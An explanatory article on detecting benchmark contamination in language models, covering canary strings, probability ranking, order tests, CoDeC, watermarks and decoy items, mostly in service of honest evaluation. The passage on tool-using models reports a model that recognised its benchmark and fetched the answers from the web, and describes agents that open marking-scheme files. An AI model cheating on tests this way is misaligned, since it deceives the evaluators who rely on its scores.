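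The idea of canary strings comes from privacy research. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) dealt with language models that memorize private details in their training text and may disclose them. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains how canary strings can protect a benchmark, using the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022. Every BIG-bench task contains a string of hexadecimal digits. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, discussions of the benchmark were supposed to include the string too.

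### Asking a model for the string

The simplest check is to ask a model for the BIG-bench string and compare its answer with the real one. The string has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, so a model can't produce it by luck.

In informal tests in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B reproduced the BIG-bench canary string, while GPT-4o mini did not. The results depended heavily on how the tester asked. Llama first replied that it had no specific knowledge of the string, but gave it correctly after the tester suggested that the model might know it. GPT-4o mini made up a string when the tester wrote the benchmark's name as "BIG-BENCH", but usually recognised the benchmark when the tester wrote "BIG-bench". The tester discarded a first attempt with Llama because the chat service had looked up the answer on the web.

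More recent models can also reproduce the string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as examples, and *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro reproduces it reliably. Comparable reports on 2026 models are hard to find.

### Ranking the string against random ones

A model may have partly memorized a string without being able to recite it. To detect this, a tester can give the model a fixed opening, such as "The canary string is", and compare the probability it assigns to the real string with the probabilities it assigns to many random strings of the same form. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure of this kind from *The Secret Sharer*.

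To a model that has never seen it, the real string is just another random string, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the tester uses n random strings and the real one comes in position r, the chance that such a model would rank it at least this high is

p = r / (n + 1)

With 999 random strings, a first place would therefore happen by chance once in 1,000 tests.

Ranking the real canary string against random strings by the probability a model gives each can be a much more sensitive test than asking the model to write the string. Suppose a model writes a 32-digit hexadecimal string one digit at a time, gives the correct digit a probability of 1/4 each time, and divides the rest equally among the other 15 digits. If it samples from these probabilities, it will write the whole string correctly with a probability of (1/4)³², or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. But the natural logarithm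 of the real string's probability is about −44, compared with about −93 for a typical random string, so the real string would easily rank first.

This method requires the model's probabilities for a text that the tester supplies, and many closed models don't provide those probabilities. Asking the model for the string requires only ordinary answers.

### When a model reproduces the string

If a model reproduces a benchmark's canary string without searching the web, its training data included at least one document containing the string, but that document may not have contained any test items. For example, *AgentFairBench* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI agents discriminate, includes the benchmark's canary string in its text. A model trained on the paper could learn the string without having seen the test files.

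*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from the reproduced string that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data. The string is weaker evidence than this conclusion requires, because Google does not filter its training data by canary string. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* notes that the string also appears in ordinary posts. It adds that Google's Dave Orr has confirmed that the company searches for the contents of tests instead. This method would keep a blog post that quotes the string but contains no test questions, so Gemini could have learned the string even if Google had removed every BIG-bench item.

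*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's method of searching for benchmark contents is weaker than filtering by canary string, because it misses benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude, and discussions of a question's answer. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is stronger, because it finds benchmark questions whether or not the string is present, but would still use both. Together, the filters would remove more than either alone, since a search for contents requires a list of benchmarks and a search for the string misses copies that lack it. Outsiders cannot tell how well Google's search works in practice.

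Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling because, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that the company filters by canary string. The filter may have missed some documents, or the string may have reached the model in a form the filter did not recognise, such as with a line break in the middle.

Training on the test items may not change a model's score. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work by Magar and Schwartz showing that a model can memorize items without using them to answer.

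### When a model fails to reproduce the string

A model's failure to reproduce the canary string is even harder to interpret. Suppose the tomato gene item comes from a file with a canary string. A student copies the question into a forum, a lecturer puts a screenshot of it on a slide, and a paper prints it as an example, all without the string. A developer who filters by the string will remove the original file but keep these copies, and the model may then memorize the item from them. Reworded duplicates normally lack the string too.

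The model may also have seen the string too few times to recite it. Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests of memorization began to succeed only when a text appeared 10 to 30 times in the training data. The BIG-bench string is on many web pages, but the string of a little-known biology benchmark may be in only one online folder. A model could train on that folder, learn some of the answers and still be unable to recite the string. A model may also decline to recite the string, as Llama did at first.

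A canary string cannot protect the source material that a test is based on. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private clinical genomics test based on published case reports. Likewise, FutureHouse can mark its own files, but it can't add a string to every copy of the protocols that ProtocolQA is based on.

### Sharing a string or choosing a new one

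Many later benchmarks use a canary string that contains the whole BIG-bench string with something added. A small biology test benefits from doing this, because a developer who filters for the BIG-bench string will also remove the test, even if nobody at the company has heard of it.

But sharing a string makes a positive result less informative. If a model reproduces only the BIG-bench part, the source could be BIG-bench, any of the benchmarks that borrowed the string, or a blog post about them. If it also reproduces the part that a particular benchmark added, the source must have contained that benchmark's own string. The makers of a biology test can therefore include the shared string for filtering and a new random string for detection.

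*AgentFairBench* has its own string and a rule for deciding whether a model has reproduced it. Software first looks for an exact match, ignoring differences in capital letters and repeated spaces. It then looks for near matches by counting the smallest number of single-character changes that turn a piece of the model's output into the string:

similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer text

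The string has 28 characters, so an output with one wrong character has a similarity of 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96. The first 22 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that guessed this label but got all six random characters wrong would still score 22/28, or about 0.79. Accepting such a score would produce false positives, so it would be safer to compare only the random characters and to use more than six.

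The benchmark's makers put the same canary string in the public folder and in every item of a private held-out set. They reason that if a model reproduces the string and its developer never had access to the public folder, the private set has leaked. But it would be hard to show that a developer never had access to a public folder or to the paper that prints the string. A separate string for the private set would make a leak much easier to recognise.

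### Strings for models that use tools

Canary strings can also help detect cheating during a test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes hiding them in places an AI agent has no legitimate reason to open. In a protocol test, for example, the tester could put a string in the file with the marking scheme. If the string turns up in the agent's output, the agent has read that file and the tester should discard the score. The absence of the string is weaker evidence, because an agent can read the file without repeating the string.

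Web search creates a similar problem outside the tester's own files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that a model with web access had identified the benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. The Decoder described the case in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

### Detection without a canary string

Testers can also look for other traces that a test set leaves in a model. An order test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the items in the order they appear online than in other orders. CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) checks whether showing the model one item helps it predict another. Makers of new tests can reword their items to embed a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, or add decoy items with deliberately assigned answers. The table shows what each method requires.

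| Method | Work before the test's release | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the canary string | Add the string to the files | Ordinary answers |
| Ranking the string against random ones | Add the string to the files | Probabilities for supplied text |
| Order test | None, if the items are already in random order | Probabilities for supplied text |
| CoDeC | None | Probabilities for supplied text |
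| Watermark | Reword the items using a secret key | The most likely next token at each point in supplied text |
| Decoy items | Add items with randomly assigned answers | Ordinary answers |

### Preferring the published order

Oren and colleagues start from the fact that most test files list their questions in an arbitrary order. Five questions can appear in 120 orders, and a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to favour the published order than any other. A model trained on the file may assign that order a higher probability because it has learned which question follows which.

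The test splits the file into groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, the tester calculates

s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole text of the group. If the model is clean, s should average zero across the groups. A standard statistical test then shows whether the average is reliably above zero.

To measure how often this works, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least 10 times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, the test detected some sets that appeared twice, but became reliable only at about four copies.

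The team then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest sign was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. This result is only suggestive, because with 31 comparisons reported, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time.

The main risk of a false positive comes from a meaningful question order. TroubleshootingBench, for example, has three questions on each protocol. If a file lists them together, reading one question makes the next two easier to predict, so even a model that never saw the file will assign a higher probability to that order than to a shuffled one. A tester could avoid this by keeping each protocol's questions together and shuffling only the protocols. Oren and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers shuffle their questions before release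 and disclose the shuffling.

The team also ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on PubMed data and so could not have seen the benchmarks. If BioMedLM had also assigned higher probability to the published order, the cause would have been the order itself. For MMLU, the team discarded 14 of 57 files because BioMedLM or an old GPT-2 model seemed to assign higher probability to their published order. BioMedLM dates from 2022, so it could also serve as a control for WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which both came out in 2024.

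WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, which is enough to give the test a good chance of finding several copies. ProtocolQA has only 108 public questions, while the smallest set in the experiment had 500, so a negative result there would mean very little. As *Excess Separability* points out, the test also misses contamination through paraphrases, a different file format or single items. For example, it would miss copies of the tomato gene question in a forum, because they would not teach a model the order of the file.

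### Adding an example from the same test

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoDeC. A tester measures the probability the model assigns to an item on its own, then measures it again with another item from the same set placed before it. If the set is new to the model, the extra item usually raises that probability by showing the style and subject of the questions. If the model has memorized the set, the extra item adds little information and can disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the share of items that become less probable when the extra item is added.

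The team tested CoDeC on models with public training data. CoDeC scored a dataset from the model's training data higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of pairs, compared with 89.6% for the ratio of compressed size to perplexity that Luo and colleagues used for BrainBench.

Some of the separation between the two groups of datasets may reflect the type of text, because the training datasets were parts of large text collections, such as papers from a preprint site, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news. A second experiment is less open to this objection because it compared the same dataset before and after training. Fine-tuning four models on individual datasets, including ones new to them, always raised the scores above 90%.

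A high CoDeC score does not prove that a model has seen the test items. Fine-tuning on part of MMLU also gave very high scores on MMLU questions the model had not seen. CoDeC therefore cannot distinguish recall of particular items from long practice on one type of question. For a biology test made from published abstracts, a model could also score high just because it had read many other abstracts.

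Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, especially those with items so varied that an extra example didn't help. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. Most of the more than 40 recent models they compared this way scored well below 80%.

CoDeC suits small biology tests better than the order test does. Its scores were stable with as few as 100 items. With the 108 ProtocolQA questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from a score of 80%.

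*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers, can conceal earlier contamination. The paper tested ten detection methods by training models on half of each benchmark's questions and checking whether the methods could tell the two halves apart. Many current models go through a lot of reinforcement learning, so a negative result from an older detection method deserves caution.

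### Watermarked questions

In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a language model to reword test questions before release. For each new token, a secret key and the two previous tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which is "red", and the model favours green tokens. The reworded questions look ordinary to a reader, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find an unusually high share.

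A model that trains on the reworded questions picks up a slight preference for the same tokens. To detect it, the tester feeds the questions to the model and records its most likely next token at each point. About half of a clean model's predictions should be green. In one experiment, 53% of a contaminated model's 47,000 predictions were green, an excess well above the margin of error of less than half a point.

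The team trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch and inserted batches of watermarked test questions a set number of times. The table shows how many points each model gained on the test and the p-value for contamination. ARC-Challenge is a companion test to ARC-Easy with harder questions.

| Batches of test questions | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain, p = 0.5 | No gain, p = 0.5 | No gain, p = 0.13 |
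| 4 | +4.3, p = 0.001 | +3.1, p = 0.06 | +5.1, p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5, p = 0.000003 | +9.9, p = 0.00003 | +10.2, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5, p < 10⁻¹² |

This test gives stronger evidence when the effect on the score is larger, which makes it more informative than a canary string. It is weakest on ARC-Challenge, the smallest of the three sets, where it failed to detect a gain of 3 points. It would probably be weaker still on a biology benchmark with a hundred short questions.

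Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model is clean. A p-value of 0.001 means that a clean model would produce evidence at least this strong once in 1,000 tests. If only 10 in 1,000 models were contaminated and the test caught them all, it would also flag about one clean model, so roughly one in 11 flagged models would be clean.

The test depends on a strong watermark and requires either the model's weights or the developer's cooperation. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) found that with a weaker watermark and four repetitions, this approach missed the contamination on two benchmarks, with p-values of 0.61 and 0.13. The paper's own method, STAMP, detected it. Like the watermark test, STAMP rewords the questions, but it keeps some versions private and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the released one.

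Rewording can easily spoil a laboratory question, as with the *E. coli* strain. Sander and colleagues found that a small rewording model garbled some technical questions and that such errors can be hard to spot, so an expert would have to check every reworded item. Questions with exact volumes, temperatures and gene names also have little wording that can be changed to carry a watermark.

### Decoy items

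*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for whether a model trained on a benchmark, using only the model's ordinary answers. Before release, the benchmark's makers add decoy questions that each contain one of several trigger phrases, and they assign each phrase a random answer letter. For example, every decoy that ends with "Take your time with this one" might have C as its listed answer, whether the question is about yeast, enzymes or plasmids. A model that trained on the file may have learned to connect the phrase with C, a connection that would be unexpected in a model that hadn't.

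The tester notes which letter the model chooses most often for each phrase and counts how many phrases match their assigned letters. Because the makers drew the letters at random, the chance of a false positive is easy to calculate. With B phrases and K options, the probability that a clean model matches at least t of them is

P = Σ (from i = t to B) C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i)

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. This holds even if the model always picks the same letter when it is unsure. With eight phrases and ten options, a clean model would match seven or more about 7 times in 10 million.

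Cheng and colleagues replaced a tenth of the items in a part of MMLU-Pro that included biology questions with decoys, then fine-tuned five open models on the altered test. When the decoys used eight phrases, each paired with an assigned answer, every contaminated model gave the assigned answer for at least seven phrases, while no clean model did so for more than one. The method also worked on open-ended questions, where the assigned answer was a particular opening sentence.

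These conditions made detection easier, because in the main experiments the models trained only on the test file. A file that appears once in a huge collection of web text would leave a much weaker trace. Test makers also cannot add decoys to a test that is already public, and a developer who identifies the decoys can remove them.

Most of the biology tests discussed so far have four options, so they need more phrases for the same certainty. With five phrases, a clean model would match all five in about 1 of every 1,000 tests, but it would match at least four in about 16. If each phrase appears in five decoys, the makers need 25 extra items, which is a small addition to WMDP-Bio but almost a quarter of the size of ProtocolQA. The makers would also publish wrong answers about biology, which could mislead a student who uses the test for revision.
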